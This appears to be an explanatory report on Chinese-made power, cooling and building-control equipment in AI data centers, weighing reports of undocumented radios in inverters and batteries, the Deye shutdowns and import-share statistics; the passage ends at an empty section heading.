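# Chinese-made power, cooling, camera and building-management equipment in AI data centers

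## What equipment keeps an AI data center running, and what can reach it remotely?

An AI data center is a building, or a campus of buildings, that houses the computers on which companies train and run AI models. Most of the money goes into the computers. McKinsey's *Beyond compute* estimates that power distribution and cooling account for only about 15 percent of equipment spending, but the computers stop without them. Facility equipment means everything that powers, cools, guards or controls the building, including transformers, batteries, chillers, pumps, cameras, and the software that runs them. It does not include the servers and network gear.

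Some facility equipment carries a Chinese brand, and some carries an American or European brand but comes from a Chinese factory or contains Chinese parts. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission, the US communications regulator, barred new models of foreign-produced power inverters (devices that turn direct current into alternating current) from the US market unless they get special approval. The FCC (2026) relied on a finding by a White House group of security agencies that a foreign firm could use an inverter's remote connection to switch it off or collect data. Whether data center equipment raises a similar concern depends first on which machines contain their own computers and who can reach those computers from outside the building.

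### From the grid to the chip

Large new sites draw between 500 megawatts and 1.5 gigawatts each, according to *Large Loads*, a report by Meier, Wright and colleagues (2026) for the Energy Systems Integration Group. A gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. Power in that quantity arrives at high voltage, more than 100,000 volts in the general layout given in the *Data Center Load Modeling Technical Reference* (2026) from NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. In that layout, a large transformer in the site's substation lowers the voltage to between 13,800 and 34,500 volts, and smaller transformers near the computer halls lower it again to between 400 and 600 volts. Between these stages, cabinets of circuit breakers and switches, called switchgear, distribute the current and cut off any branch that develops a fault.

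Backup power comes from generators and batteries. Diesel generators can run for as long as the fuel lasts, but they need more than five seconds to start, and the load has to move onto them gradually. An automatic transfer switch switches the load from the grid to the generators. When the grid fails, a battery unit called an uninterruptible power supply (UPS) carries the load until the generators take over. Meier and colleagues give typical UPS running times of one to two minutes at very large (hyperscale) sites, five minutes at cloud sites and sites that rent space to many customers, and 10 to 15 minutes at sites that serve financial firms.

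Most large UPS units work by double conversion. A rectifier turns the incoming alternating current into direct current, which also keeps the battery charged, and an inverter turns it back into alternating current for the computers. If the grid fails, the battery feeds the inverter and the output continues without a break. To save energy, many operators run their units in eco-mode, which sends the current around both converters through an electronic switch. The computers then depend on the unit's control logic to detect a grid disturbance and bring the converters back, which can take less than two milliseconds, according to NERC.

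Meier and colleagues report that AI training centers typically have no UPS for their computing equipment, while NERC says only that some AI sites operate this way. Training software regularly saves a snapshot of its progress, called a checkpoint, so a power cut erases only the work done since the last one. A flaw in a UPS would therefore matter more at a site that serves customers around the clock than at some of the largest training sites.

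The last power conversions happen in the rack. A power supply turns alternating current into direct current, usually at 54 volts, and further converters lower the voltage to less than one volt at the chip, as the diagrams in Texas Instruments' *Data centers evolve to meet AI's massive power needs* (2025) show. Some large companies also put batteries in the rack, beside the power supply, instead of using a large central UPS.

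This layout is changing because racks now draw so much power. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800 VDC Power Architecture from Concept to Production* reports that Nvidia's roadmap runs from 145 kilowatts per rack to 330, then 570, and later a megawatt. In the newer designs, large rectifiers convert the supply to direct current once, at 400 or 800 volts, either at the edge of the building or in a cabinet beside the racks. Meier and colleagues note that the 800-volt version carries 85 percent more power through the same conductor. Some designs also replace the iron transformer with a solid-state transformer, which does the same job with fast electronic switches. McKinsey's *The shift to 800-volt DC at data centers* describes a possible move from copper and iron toward semiconductors, power electronics and control software. That would put more of the power path under the control of firmware, the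 software stored in a device to run its hardware.

### From the chip to the outside air

Almost all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. In a liquid-cooled AI rack, liquid picks up this heat as it flows through a cold plate, a metal block with fine channels that sits on each chip. Pipes carry the warm liquid to a coolant distribution unit, which passes the heat to the building's water loop through a heat exchanger and pumps the cooled liquid back to the racks. The building loop runs to a chiller, a large refrigeration machine, and the heat then goes to a cooling tower, where evaporating water carries it into the air. Some sites can leave the chiller off in cool weather. Fans and air handlers remove the heat that the liquid does not pick up.

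Cooling at this scale uses a lot of electricity. Engineers measure it by power usage effectiveness, the energy a whole site uses divided by the energy its computers use. NERC puts conventional sites with evaporative cooling below 1.1 and says that closed-loop liquid cooling can push the figure above 1.3. At 1.3, a site whose computers draw 1,000 megawatts needs about 300 megawatts more for cooling. Many of the pumps, fans and chillers run on variable-frequency drives, which control a motor's speed. Each drive converts the supply to direct current, then uses a small inverter to produce alternating current at the frequency the motor needs.

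Anyone who can change a machine's firmware or settings can change how the machine behaves. Meier and colleagues describe a data center where 40 UPS units began to oscillate under high load. Lowering the gain in the rectifiers' control loop stopped the oscillation. A cold plate or a copper cable can't be adjusted this way. Most facility equipment combines a passive body with an electronic controller.

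| Equipment | Passive part | Part with a processor and firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional transformer | Iron core, copper windings | Voltage-adjustment controls and monitors, where fitted |
| Switchgear | Busbars, breaker contacts | Digital relays that trip the breakers |
| Generator | Engine, alternator | Start and load controller |
| UPS | Battery cells | Rectifier, inverter, battery converter, network card |
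| Rack power supply | Connectors, casing | Converter controls |
| Cold plate and pipes | All of it | None |
| Coolant distribution unit | Heat exchanger, pump body | Motor drives, sensors, controller |
| Chiller and cooling tower | Compressor, coils, fill | Motor drives, controller |

### The control layer

NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) defines operational technology as programmable systems and devices that interact with the physical environment or manage devices that do. In a data center, the largest piece is usually the building-management system, the software and controllers that run cooling, ventilation and alarms. These systems increasingly coordinate lighting and door access too, according to *Security and Human-Centered Assessment of BACnet-Controlled DALI Infrastructure* (2026). On the electrical side, a supervisory system gathers readings from relays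 and sensors and lets an operator open or close a breaker from a screen. Cameras are also networked, and the power strips in the racks can be too. The supplier Giga Energy describes models that let staff switch a single outlet off and on without a site visit.

Controllers communicate through shared protocols, so equipment from different makers can work together. BACnet, a standard maintained by a committee of the engineering society ASHRAE, is common in building systems, and Modbus is common in both building and electrical systems. Their designers wanted reliability, and many installations cannot check who sent a command. BACnet is designed to let one device send commands to another and change its values. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (2026) treats this as an inherent weakness, because an intruder can use the same function to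 feed a controller false data.

Safer versions of these protocols exist, but few operators use them. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published its findings on the reasons on February 10, 2026, as MeriTalk reported. According to Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on*, upgrading a component to support secure communication can cost as much as the original component, and operators fear that an expired security certificate could block a critical safety message. CISA interviewed operators in water, transport, chemicals, energy, and food and agriculture, but not in data centers. Its findings apply to data centers only to the extent that they use the same protocols, and a new AI site with a large security staff may well do better.

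Unauthenticated commands do not by themselves let anyone into the network. The experiments in *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities* start with an attacker already inside, through a compromised office system or physical access. Flaws in the software that connects controllers can be more serious. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (2026) counts 13 critical vulnerabilities during 2025 in one product, the Niagara Framework, which has more than a million installations and is made by an American company, Honeywell's Tridium.

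### Ways in from outside

Monitoring software needs a network connection to every device it monitors. According to ITPro's *Cybersecurity Guidance for Data Center Power and Cooling Infrastructure Systems*, those networks often extend to remote servers, corporate IT systems, mobile devices and outside cloud services. With cloud monitoring, a UPS or chiller sends its readings to the vendor's server, and the owner views them on a web page or phone. Because the device opens this connection from inside the network, a firewall that blocks only incoming traffic will let it through. If the service also accepts commands, the vendor can act on the machine as well as monitor it.

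Many owners also pay vendors to diagnose faults remotely, which gives the vendors' engineers a standing login. The Australian Cyber Security Centre lists insecure remote access points among the common ways into operational technology, along with outdated firmware, weak authentication and poor separation between office and control networks. A cellular modem inside a machine is harder to control because its traffic goes over a phone network and bypasses the owner's firewall. If the product's documentation omits the modem, the owner may not know it is there.

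A firmware update could introduce a harmful change, but an owner who blocks updates keeps the old flaws. When the FCC listed foreign-produced inverters, it allowed already authorized models to keep receiving updates until at least January 1, 2029, so that makers can patch vulnerabilities and keep the devices working (FCC, 2026). Visiting technicians pose a similar risk, because they can connect a laptop or memory stick directly to the controller even if the site is cut off from the internet.

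Data centers may gain more remote connections. After data centers suddenly disconnected and disturbed the grid, Idaho National Laboratory's *Digital Assurance for Grid Reliability in the Era of Large Load Growth* (2026) called for two-way digital links between grid operators and large sites. These links would help keep the grid stable, but each would add another outside connection to a site's controls.

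CISA and its partners warn that attackers go after particular products rather than particular organizations, so a site's exposure depends heavily on what it has installed, and even an obscure operator may be attacked. In October 2026, attackers got into the refrigeration controllers of hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperatures until stores had to throw out stock. *Data Center Security* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, cites the incident as a warning to data center developers.

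### Inverters, rectifiers and UPS units

A rectifier turns alternating current into direct current, and an inverter does the reverse. A UPS contains both, with a battery between them. In an ordinary UPS, the inverter supplies the computers, and when the unit switches to battery, it isolates them from the grid. The inverter at a solar farm or a grid battery runs in parallel with the grid and feeds power into it. The term for such a device in the US product standard UL 1741 is "utility-interactive", which does not describe an ordinary UPS.

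Steptoe's *FCC Substantially Revises Covered List Restrictions on Foreign-Produced Power Inverters* explains that the FCC's first listing, in July 2026, covered devices that convert power in either direction if they had a remote connection. That could include rectifiers and UPS units. On August 20, the FCC (2026) narrowed the listing to utility-interactive inverters with a wired or wireless remote link, including those with space for a communication module that hasn't been installed. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) now considers ordinary rectifiers and UPS units less likely to be covered, but advises checking any equipment that is both utility-connected and capable of remote communication.

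The Department of War justified the change by saying that the risk from inverters that cannot connect to the grid is "limited to local impacts" that operators can generally manage themselves. But local impacts are what the owner of an AI cluster worries about, and they might not stay local. According to Idaho National Laboratory, about 60 data centers in Virginia dropped 1.5 gigawatts of load in July 2024 when their UPS settings moved them to backup power after a line fault.

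### Four meanings of "Chinese-made"

People use "Chinese-made" in at least four senses, and a product can be Chinese in one and not in another. The most common sense refers to the brand, so a Hikvision security camera is Chinese in this sense wherever it is made. The FCC lists Hikvision as a company on its Covered List of equipment that cannot get the authorization most new electronics need for sale in the United States.

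An inverter that a German company builds in China is Chinese by assembly and German by brand. The FCC's inverter rule goes by place of production, "regardless of the nationality of the producer". It covers production in any foreign country, so the same company's inverters from a German factory would fall under it too.

An inverter assembled in the United States could contain a cellular modem from a Chinese supplier and still qualify as domestic. The FCC counts a US-manufactured inverter as domestic if American components make up more than 65 percent of the total component cost, a threshold that rises to 75 percent in 2029. A modem accounts for little of a large inverter's cost, so the inverter can pass this test whatever country the modem comes from, even though the modem is the part that matters most for remote access.

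The fourth sense covers software and cloud services. A battery system made in South Korea may send its data to a monitoring app run by a company in China. The Covered List includes equipment and some services, such as video surveillance services from Huawei. WilmerHale advises developers to find out where a vendor designs, manufactures, assembles, programs, updates and services each critical system, along with its firmware and software. For remote access, where the vendor programs, updates and services the product matters more than where it is made. For example, an American UPS that gets updates from a server in China has a live link to that server, while a Hikvision camera on a network with no outside connection gives its maker no live link to the site.

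## What was found in Chinese inverters and batteries in 2025?

On May 14, 2025, Reuters reported that US experts had found communication devices not listed in the product documents inside some Chinese-made solar inverters and batteries. The story did not mention data centers, but it is relevant to them because it is the best-known public allegation that Chinese manufacturers ship power equipment with backdoors, and because the US rail regulator and 52 members of Congress have since cited it.

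### The Reuters story

Reporter Sarah McFarlane's story, republished by TechCentral, relied on two unnamed people who had no permission to speak to the press. Both said that US experts who take apart grid-connected equipment to look for security problems had found "rogue" communication devices in some Chinese solar inverters. One said that over the previous nine months experts had also found undocumented devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries from several Chinese suppliers.

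The inverter claim rests on two people and the battery claim on one. Reuters reported cellular radios only in the batteries and did not say what kind of device the experts found in the inverters. Both people refused to name the makers or say how many devices had been found. Reuters could not find out how many machines the experts had opened, so it is unclear whether the finds were common or rare.

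The two people said an extra radio could carry traffic around the firewalls that utilities usually use to stop their inverters communicating directly with China. Someone could then switch inverters off or change their settings. One of the people called this "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid". That was an inference from the presence of the radios, and Reuters did not report that anyone had seen one of the devices send data or accept a command.

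The US Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the findings. A spokesman said that manufacturers often fail to disclose and document what their products can do, that undisclosed functions "may not have malicious intent", and that buyers still need to know about them. The Chinese embassy in Washington accused the story's sources of smearing China's achievements in infrastructure.

### The meaning of "undocumented"

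An undocumented communication component is a radio, modem or other communication part that the product's documentation does not list. Whether a part counts as undocumented therefore depends on which documents the inspector checked. Facilities Dive reported that the devices counted as rogue because the makers had not disclosed them in the software bill of materials. That document is an inventory of a product's software, so a complete one could still omit a modem, which would appear in a hardware bill of materials.

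The Department of Energy later noted that a site owner's "as built" documentation, which records how an installation was actually put together, often covers only the communication features that are switched on. An inverter with a dormant Bluetooth chip would then contain an undocumented part even if the maker had never tried to hide it.

Finding a part also doesn't show what it can do. A modem on a circuit board may have no power, or it may have power but no antenna or SIM card. It may be online but able only to send temperature readings, or it may be connected to the controls and accept commands. A hostile user needs that connection to the controls to switch anything off. Reuters did not report which of these was true of the devices.

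According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Battery Energy Storage Systems Report* (2024), many supply contracts bar the companies that assemble battery systems from inspecting or reverse-engineering the inverters and controllers they buy, even when the supplier is American. An assembler can therefore write its own software for the system and still know little about the hardware and firmware in those parts.

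### Critics and industry

Nobody appears to have published photographs of the opened inverters or batteries, the part numbers of the devices found inside, or a recording of their traffic. Hobbyists do publish this kind of detail. *Deye Solar Hybrid Inverter EXTREME TEARDOWN* (2024), a forum thread, identifies a Chinese inverter's main processor as a Texas Instruments chip, its power relays as Panasonic's and its display chip as GigaDevice's. With a part number, an outside engineer could look up what a device does and check whether it also appears in models sold elsewhere.

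Two days after the Reuters story, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Communications Backdoor in Chinese Power Inverters*, called it "short on fact and long on innuendo" and asked for more details and credible named sources. The solar trade publication pv magazine's *Hidden devices found in Chinese-made inverters in the US, reports Reuters* (2025) repeated the claims but noted that the magazine could not verify them. The lack of detail could be due to weak evidence, but the work may also be classified, or contracts like those Idaho National Laboratory describes may stop a company from publishing what it saw. Readers outside the government cannot tell which explanation is right.

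Industry groups in the United States and Europe accepted the story without offering evidence of their own. Abigail Ross Hopper, head of the US solar trade body SEIA, called it a serious issue in PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025), and said it gave Congress more reason to keep the tax credits that bring inverter factories to the United States. The European Solar Manufacturing Council, whose members compete with Chinese suppliers, called the security risk systemic and asked the European Commission to examine makers for possible sabotage and espionage. Both groups stood to gain from restrictions on Chinese inverters or subsidies for domestic ones. Their statements do not corroborate the finds, though the groups may be right about the risk.

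Some US officials thought the alarm was overdone. Nick Myers, vice chair of the commission that regulates Arizona's utilities, led an inquiry and called the issue a "nothingburger" in The Washington Post's *Chinese-made solar inverters could be weaponized against U.S., experts say* (2025). He reasoned that Arizona's utilities had few or none of the inverters, so losing them all at once would do little harm. He did not dispute that the devices exist. In the same article, the research company Strider Technologies reported that more than 85 percent of the utilities it surveyed used inverters from companies with ties to the Chinese government and military. Those utilities generate 12 percent of the country's electricity.

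### Innocent and hostile explanations

Four explanations could account for a communication part that the papers do not list. Each would leave different traces.

| Explanation | How the part gets there | What an inspector would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| Shared circuit board | The maker uses one board in many products and leaves the unused parts on it | The same part in every unit of the model; no antenna, SIM card or working driver software |
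| Monitoring modem | The maker or installer fits it to collect performance data | Traffic to the maker's known monitoring service, mostly readings |
| Poor paperwork | The maker knows about the part but leaves it out of the buyer's documents | The part in the maker's own design files, or in the manual for another market |
| Planted channel | Someone adds it to gain secret access | The part missing from the design files or present only in some shipments; software that conceals it; a path to the controls |

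The shared board is plausible. A commenter under Schneier's post pointed out that makers save money by buying one common chip with several radios built in, even for products that need none of them. Radios also have ordinary uses in this equipment. For example, Idaho National Laboratory describes a gateway from the American company Enphase that sends a home solar system's readings through the owner's router or a cellular modem.

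The evidence for the monitoring modem is stronger. Battery makers commonly collect condition and performance data from batteries after they sell them, to catch early signs of failure. The Chinese battery maker CATL advertises this service. The laboratory wrote that, to exchange the data, the battery system has to communicate outside the firewall of the utility or the company that assembled it, and that these links are "poorly documented" in most installations. The American companies Tesla and Fluence work this way too. The people who spoke to Reuters were alarmed by undocumented links that bypass the firewall, but the industry's normal battery monitoring also fits that description. Makers also collect the data for safety reasons, because fire investigators have often required it.

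A monitoring link installed for an innocent purpose can still be harmful. Good practice is to keep monitoring separate from control, ideally with a one-way connection that lets readings out and nothing in. Idaho National Laboratory lists monitoring links to offshore sites that are not separated from control, as the standards require, among the faults of Chinese-sourced power electronics. If such a link also carries commands, the owner needs to know who controls the server today, because the maker's original intention offers little assurance.

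Photographs would show only that a part is present. Captured traffic would also show whether a modem sends hourly readings to the maker's public monitoring service or contacts an unexplained address. Another of Schneier's commenters noted that a cellular radio in the United States has to use an American phone network, so the carrier could see whether the device was connecting at all. A planted device that stays inactive until someone needs it would be the hardest to identify, because from outside it looks like an unused chip on a shared board. An inspector would have to read the firmware for code that could activate it.

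### How the claim spread

On August 20, 2025, the US Federal Highway Administration warned transport agencies about undocumented cellular radios in inverters and battery-management systems, the electronics that control a battery's charging and safety. Reuters saw the four-page note and reported on it in September, in a story TimesLIVE published as *US warns hidden radios may be embedded in solar-powered highway infrastructure* (2025). The equipment powers road signs, traffic cameras, weather stations and vehicle chargers. The agency described the affected products as foreign-made but did not name a country. It advised road authorities to inventory their inverters, scan them for unexpected radio signals, and disable or remove any undocumented radios.

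The highway advisory may not be independent confirmation of the May Reuters story. It mentioned federal and state reporting and "national-level assessments", but the Department of Transportation told Reuters that the advisory "summarises public and unclassified reporting", and the May story was by then the most prominent public reporting on the subject. The advisory also placed the cellular radios in both inverters and batteries, while Reuters had specified them only for batteries. Unless the agency had its own source, the advisory had broadened the original claim.

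The Federal Railroad Administration went further on January 29, 2026, writing in its *Railroad Operating Technology Cybersecurity Safety Alert 2026-01* (2026) that a Department of Energy report had "corroborated" the news reports. The alert covers inverters and batteries that power signals and grade crossings. Its footnote cites Idaho National Laboratory's battery report, which is dated November 1, 2024. The Department of Energy announced that report on January 17, 2025, in *New CESER Report Offers Supply Chain Mitigation Strategies for Battery Storage Systems* (2025), four months before Reuters published. The report supports the claim that makers keep poorly documented links to their batteries, but it treats those links as common practice across the industry, with Chinese suppliers as the greater worry, which is a much weaker finding than the discovery of a secret radio. The rail agency's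 advice to treat inverters and battery-management systems as networked operational technology instead of passive appliances is sound whichever account is true.

Others have dropped the hedges. In a late 2025 letter to the Commerce Department, members of Congress wrote that Reuters had "revealed" undisclosed communication devices in inverters across the nation (Office of Rep. Fulcher, 2025). In Energy-Storage.news' *Standardisation is making US BESS an easy target for cyberattacks* (2026), Peter Fox-Penner of the consultancy Brattle spoke of "documented cases" of hidden communication equipment in Chinese inverters, without naming a maker, a model or a document. Fox-Penner added that no similar finds had come to light in equipment from other countries, though far fewer inverters come from them. According to Idaho National Laboratory, 90 percent of US solar inverters are made in China or use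 Chinese parts, so inspectors would find most undocumented parts in Chinese equipment even if every country's makers were equally careless.

### The Department of Energy's inspection

The most direct official test was an inspection of about 30 inverters by the Department of Energy's national laboratories, in response to the press reports. The department described the results in an analysis dated January 20, 2026, which it sent to companies in the energy sector but did not publish. pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) reports that the communications of two inverters differed from the official documentation, and that the department judged both cases "non-malicious" and "non-intentional". Nichola Groom of Reuters, which broke the original story, also saw the analysis and quoted its main conclusion that there was "no definitive evidence" of deliberately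 installed malicious wireless functions.

This considerably weakens the hostile interpretation of the inverter claim. It also somewhat supports the basic claim that experts found inverters that did not match their documentation, because two of the 30 did not. Those two may be the inverters that the people quoted in 2025 meant, but neither account gives enough detail to tell.

A sample of 30 can rule out only a common problem. If a fraction *p* of all Chinese inverters contained a malicious device and the laboratories had picked their 30 at random, the chance of finding none would be (1 − *p*)^30, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.095. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, a clean result is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about one inverter in ten. The true limit could be lower, because units of one model share a design, so opening one reveals a good deal about the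 rest. It could also be higher, because somebody who wanted to plant a device might choose a few shipments to important customers, which a general sample would probably miss.

The analysis has two larger gaps. It covered inverters, not batteries, so it did not test the claim about cellular radios in batteries, which still rests on one unnamed person's account. The department also did not publish the analysis, so outsiders cannot see which makers the laboratories chose or how they decided that the two discrepancies were unintentional.

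The department still saw a risk in the supply chain. It advised owners to check which communication functions their inverters have and switch off any they do not need, and it recommended firmware analysis and US-based maintenance companies. It thought one compromised inverter was unlikely to affect the whole grid, but that manipulating many sites together might, though this would be harder. Six months later the FCC listed foreign-produced inverters anyway. PV Tech's *US government bans foreign-produced inverters* noted the awkward timing, although the listing is based on ordinary remote connections, not hidden radios.

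### The Danish circuit boards

A week after the Reuters story, the trade association Green Power Denmark told the newspaper Berlingske that inspectors had found unexplained components in electronics from abroad, according to doi.dk's *Electronics for the Danish energy sector contained mysterious parts* (2025). The association's technical director, Jørgen Christensen, told Reuters the parts were on printed circuit boards meant for energy supply equipment. Christensen did not know how serious the matter was, or whether anyone had acted in bad faith.

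In June, Green Power Denmark told pv magazine that the boards had nothing to do with solar inverters or with the American reports, which many readers had connected to them. The association would not say what equipment the boards were for, but it said their designers had intended them for a range of uses. That fits the shared-board explanation well, since a general-purpose board will carry parts that a particular customer does not need. Christensen still held that the components should not have been there, and the association was asking its suppliers why they were. The investigation was still open.

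A named organization stands behind the Danish report, unlike the American one, but the published accounts give just as little of the detail an engineer would need. They do not identify the components as communication devices. SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's association, nevertheless used the find to argue for stricter cybersecurity rules, although its chief executive, Walburga Hemetsberger, acknowledged in an email to pv magazine that the components were not solar ones.

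### Deye: control without a hidden part

In November 2024, half a year before the Reuters story, some inverters made by the Chinese company Deye stopped working. Their screens showed a message that the inverter was not allowed in the owner's country, with a contact to call. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, a post on a German technology blog, gives the date as November 15. The message named the United States, Britain and Pakistan, and owners also reported dead inverters in Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama.

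The background was a commercial dispute. Deye makes inverters for the American company Sol-Ark, which has had the exclusive right to sell them in the United States since 2018. Other dealers had been selling Deye-brand units there anyway, and Sol-Ark had gone to court over those sales. Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and offered affected households replacement inverters at a reduced price.

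Deye denied having controlled anything remotely. In its statement to heise online's *Photovoltaics*, the company said that only "a few inverters," all in the United States, had displayed a message. It said its inverters regularly check whether they are authorized for the place where they are running and automatically display the warning if the check fails. Deye said the purpose was safety, because the units lacked the certification that US standards require.

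The company's account does not fit the reports from other countries, although those come mostly from forum posts and readers' comments. One BornCity reader wrote that an inverter in Costa Rica stayed off for 16 days until Deye supplied a code, and that it had different firmware afterwards. BornCity also reported that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which suggests the shutdown depended on a message from outside. The blog's theory that Deye picked the machines by serial number is a guess.

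The disagreement about whether someone at Deye sent a command matters little to an owner. Either way, Deye's software controlled whether a machine the customer had bought and installed would run, based on sales territory. This required only firmware and perhaps the internet connection the owner had set up for monitoring, not a secret radio, so an inspector with a complete list of hardware parts would have found nothing wrong. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, cited the episode in its 2025 report as a case of a Chinese maker disabling devices in the United States during a contract dispute, according to The Washington Post.

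No government is known to have used this kind of control against a power grid. DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* reported in May 2026 that there was no known case of Chinese-made inverters being used to shut down part of a European grid. Christoph Podewils of the European Solar Manufacturing Council told DW that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch", normally for safety or to stabilize the grid. Robert M. Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told The Washington Post that he had seen no evidence of Chinese plans to hack inverters at US plants. The lack of known cases is evidence against any claim that such attacks are routine. It is weaker evidence against an attack in a crisis, because a government that had prepared such a shutdown would have reason to hold it back until then.

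### From solar farms to data centers

None of these reports describes anything found in a data center. The American claims concern solar inverters and batteries, the highway and rail warnings concern roadside and trackside power equipment, and the Danish boards were for energy supply equipment that nobody has identified. The lawmakers' letter to the Commerce Department mentions data centers only as a reason for growing demand on the grid.

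The findings about inverters apply only partly to data centers. The inverter in a UPS is a different product from the ones the laboratories opened, often from a different maker, so neither the Department of Energy's clean result nor the Reuters story settles whether it is compromised. The battery claim is more relevant. A data center may have lithium batteries in its UPS rooms, in its racks or beside its substation. These have battery-management systems, and their makers often want to monitor them. If Idaho National Laboratory is right about common practice, an operator should expect to find communication links that the papers barely mention, even if no one has planted a radio.

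The Deye episode also raises the question of whether any data center equipment will refuse to run when a license or regional check fails. A household whose inverter locks itself loses its solar power, or in the worst case all its electricity. If a UPS locked itself during a grid failure, the computers it supplies would lose power. There is no public evidence that any data center UPS contains such a check. An operator would have to look for one in the firmware and the contract, because a search for hidden hardware would not find it.

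Phil Tonkin of Dragos told Energy-Storage.news that nobody can exploit a hidden back door in a device that cannot communicate with the outside. A firewall cannot stop a hidden cellular modem from communicating, so the highway agency's advice to scan for unexpected signals would apply to battery rooms as well as road signs.

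## How much data center equipment comes from China?

Nobody appears to have published a count of the Chinese-made equipment in AI data centers, and the available figures measure related things. Customs statistics record which country an import came from, but they don't separate transformers for AI data centers from those for other users, such as sawmills. Market rankings count sales by brand, often worldwide, and supply-chain estimates track parts and raw materials. For transformers alone, these measures give figures from 3 percent to 60 percent.

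The most detailed data cover imports into the United States. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025) gives China's share of several categories in 2024. The Coalition for Prosperous America, which represents American producers and wants more trade restrictions, reports official Census Bureau figures for 2025 in *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*. The most recent figures, for the 12 months to June 2026, come from Rystad Energy's *US executive order targets Chinese grid hardware* (2026).

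| Equipment | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, 2024 | Coalition for a Prosperous America, 2025 | Rystad Energy, year to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | 54% (low-voltage), 10% (high-voltage) | 10% (including power converters) | 3% |
| Switchgear | – | 6% | Under 1% (high-voltage breakers only) |
| Lithium-ion batteries | 61% (excluding electric vehicles) | 59% | 50% |
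| Rectifiers | 33% | – | – |
| Inverters | 29% | – | – |
| UPS units and rack power supplies | No separate figure | No separate figure | – |
| Chillers and coolant distribution units | – | No separate figure | – |

These figures are all shares of imports, so they leave out equipment made in the United States. They are also based only on where the finished product came from, not on its brand or who made its parts.

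### Transformers and switchgear

The transformer figures differ partly because they cover different goods. Low-voltage transformers probably include many small units unrelated to data centers. The coalition's 10 percent covers a whole customs heading, which includes power converters as well as transformers. China's share of that heading was 27 percent in 2020, and the coalition attributes the decline to tariffs. The trade site Techstrong IT put China's share of "certain transformer and switchgear categories" near 30 percent. It did not name the categories, and China's share of both classes as a whole is far lower in customs data.

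US imports of high-power Chinese transformers have nevertheless grown. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie counted over 8,000 units in 2025, up from under 1,500 three years earlier, as The Standard's *US AI expansion hit by power shortages* reported. A unit count counts every transformer equally, whatever its size, while a share by value depends mostly on the expensive ones. Total imports have also grown quickly, so Chinese makers can sell more units and still lose share.

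The coalition attributes these imports to utilities, but Ben Boucher, a supply-chain analyst at Wood Mackenzie, said utilities have largely avoided Chinese suppliers since an earlier federal ban. In Wood Mackenzie's *US executive order banning Chinese bulk-power equipment*, he said data centers have been using Chinese units to shorten the wait, especially for transformers of 100 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more. A 100 MVA transformer can supply roughly 100 megawatts, so a one-gigawatt site needs about ten.

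If Boucher is right, the national figure could badly understate China's share at data centers. As a hypothetical example, if data centers bought a tenth of all imported transformers by value, including all the Chinese ones, a national share of 3 percent would mean that 30 percent of the data centers' imported transformers were Chinese. Boucher gave no figure for data centers, so the real share could be well below or above 30 percent.

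Hainan Jinpan Smart Technology is the Chinese transformer maker with the best-documented data center business. According to the Indian newspaper Mint, its new data center orders in the first half of 2026 more than quadrupled from a year earlier, and its backlog of such orders nearly tripled. Mint reported surging demand from AI projects, particularly in North America, for both Jinpan and its South Korean competitor HD Hyundai Electric. The number of American sites with Jinpan transformers cannot be inferred from this growth, because the company's earlier orders may have been small.

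Some Chinese transformers may also reach the United States through other countries. Between 2020 and 2025, annual Chinese exports to Vietnam under the transformer heading rose by $1.5 billion, and annual American imports from Vietnam rose by almost the same amount. The Coalition for a Prosperous America sees this as a sign of possible rerouting to avoid tariffs and wants an official investigation. But Vietnam also needs transformers for its own grid, and its electronics factories use power converters that fall under the same heading. Even if every import from Vietnam under this heading were Chinese, China's 2025 share of American imports in the category would rise only from 10 percent to about 16. American imports from Thailand grew by $2.5 billion and Chinese shipments to Thailand by $1.1 billion, so rerouting could explain less than half of the increase.

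China's position in switchgear is much weaker. Mexico supplies 40 percent of American imports, and the coalition's own data rule out large-scale relabeling of Chinese switchgear there, since over the whole period China sold Mexico $0.46 billion of switchgear while Mexico sold the United States $41.5 billion. These figures cover only finished switchgear, so they would not include any Chinese sensors or relays inside Mexican cabinets.

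### Batteries

China's share of American lithium-ion battery imports rose from 44 percent in 2020 to a peak of 71 percent in 2023. It has since fallen to 50 percent, compared with 15 percent for South Korea and 13 percent for Japan, according to Rystad Energy. The Chinese company CATL is the leading supplier of large energy storage systems to the United States, the coalition reports.

South Korea and Japan each supplied more complete battery storage systems than China in the first half of 2026, according to *What the US executive order on bulk-power systems gets right* (Derentz, Willey and Bazilian, 2026). The same article names China as the main source of lithium-ion batteries generally, so the two rankings must cover different goods. Tariffs may explain part of the shift away from China, because the rate on Chinese batteries other than those for electric vehicles rose from 7.5 to 25 percent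 on January 1, 2026.

Korean and American batteries can still depend on China. Most large storage batteries use lithium iron phosphate cells, and China makes more than 98 percent of the world's supply of these cells and 99 percent of the cathode material for them, according to the coalition. Ford is spending $2 billion to convert a Kentucky factory to make these cells under license from CATL. Relying on Chinese cathodes is only a supply problem, but Chinese battery-management systems could also pose a security problem. Willey writes that China also dominates production of battery-management systems and that battery systems from allied countries often contain Chinese parts, but gives no percentage for either.

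These lithium figures have little bearing on older UPS rooms. Lead-acid batteries meet about 90 percent of American UPS demand, according to the coalition. Lithium matters more in the storage units that developers install beside data centers. These units may help a site get a grid connection sooner by letting it cut its draw at peak hours.

### UPS units and rack power supplies

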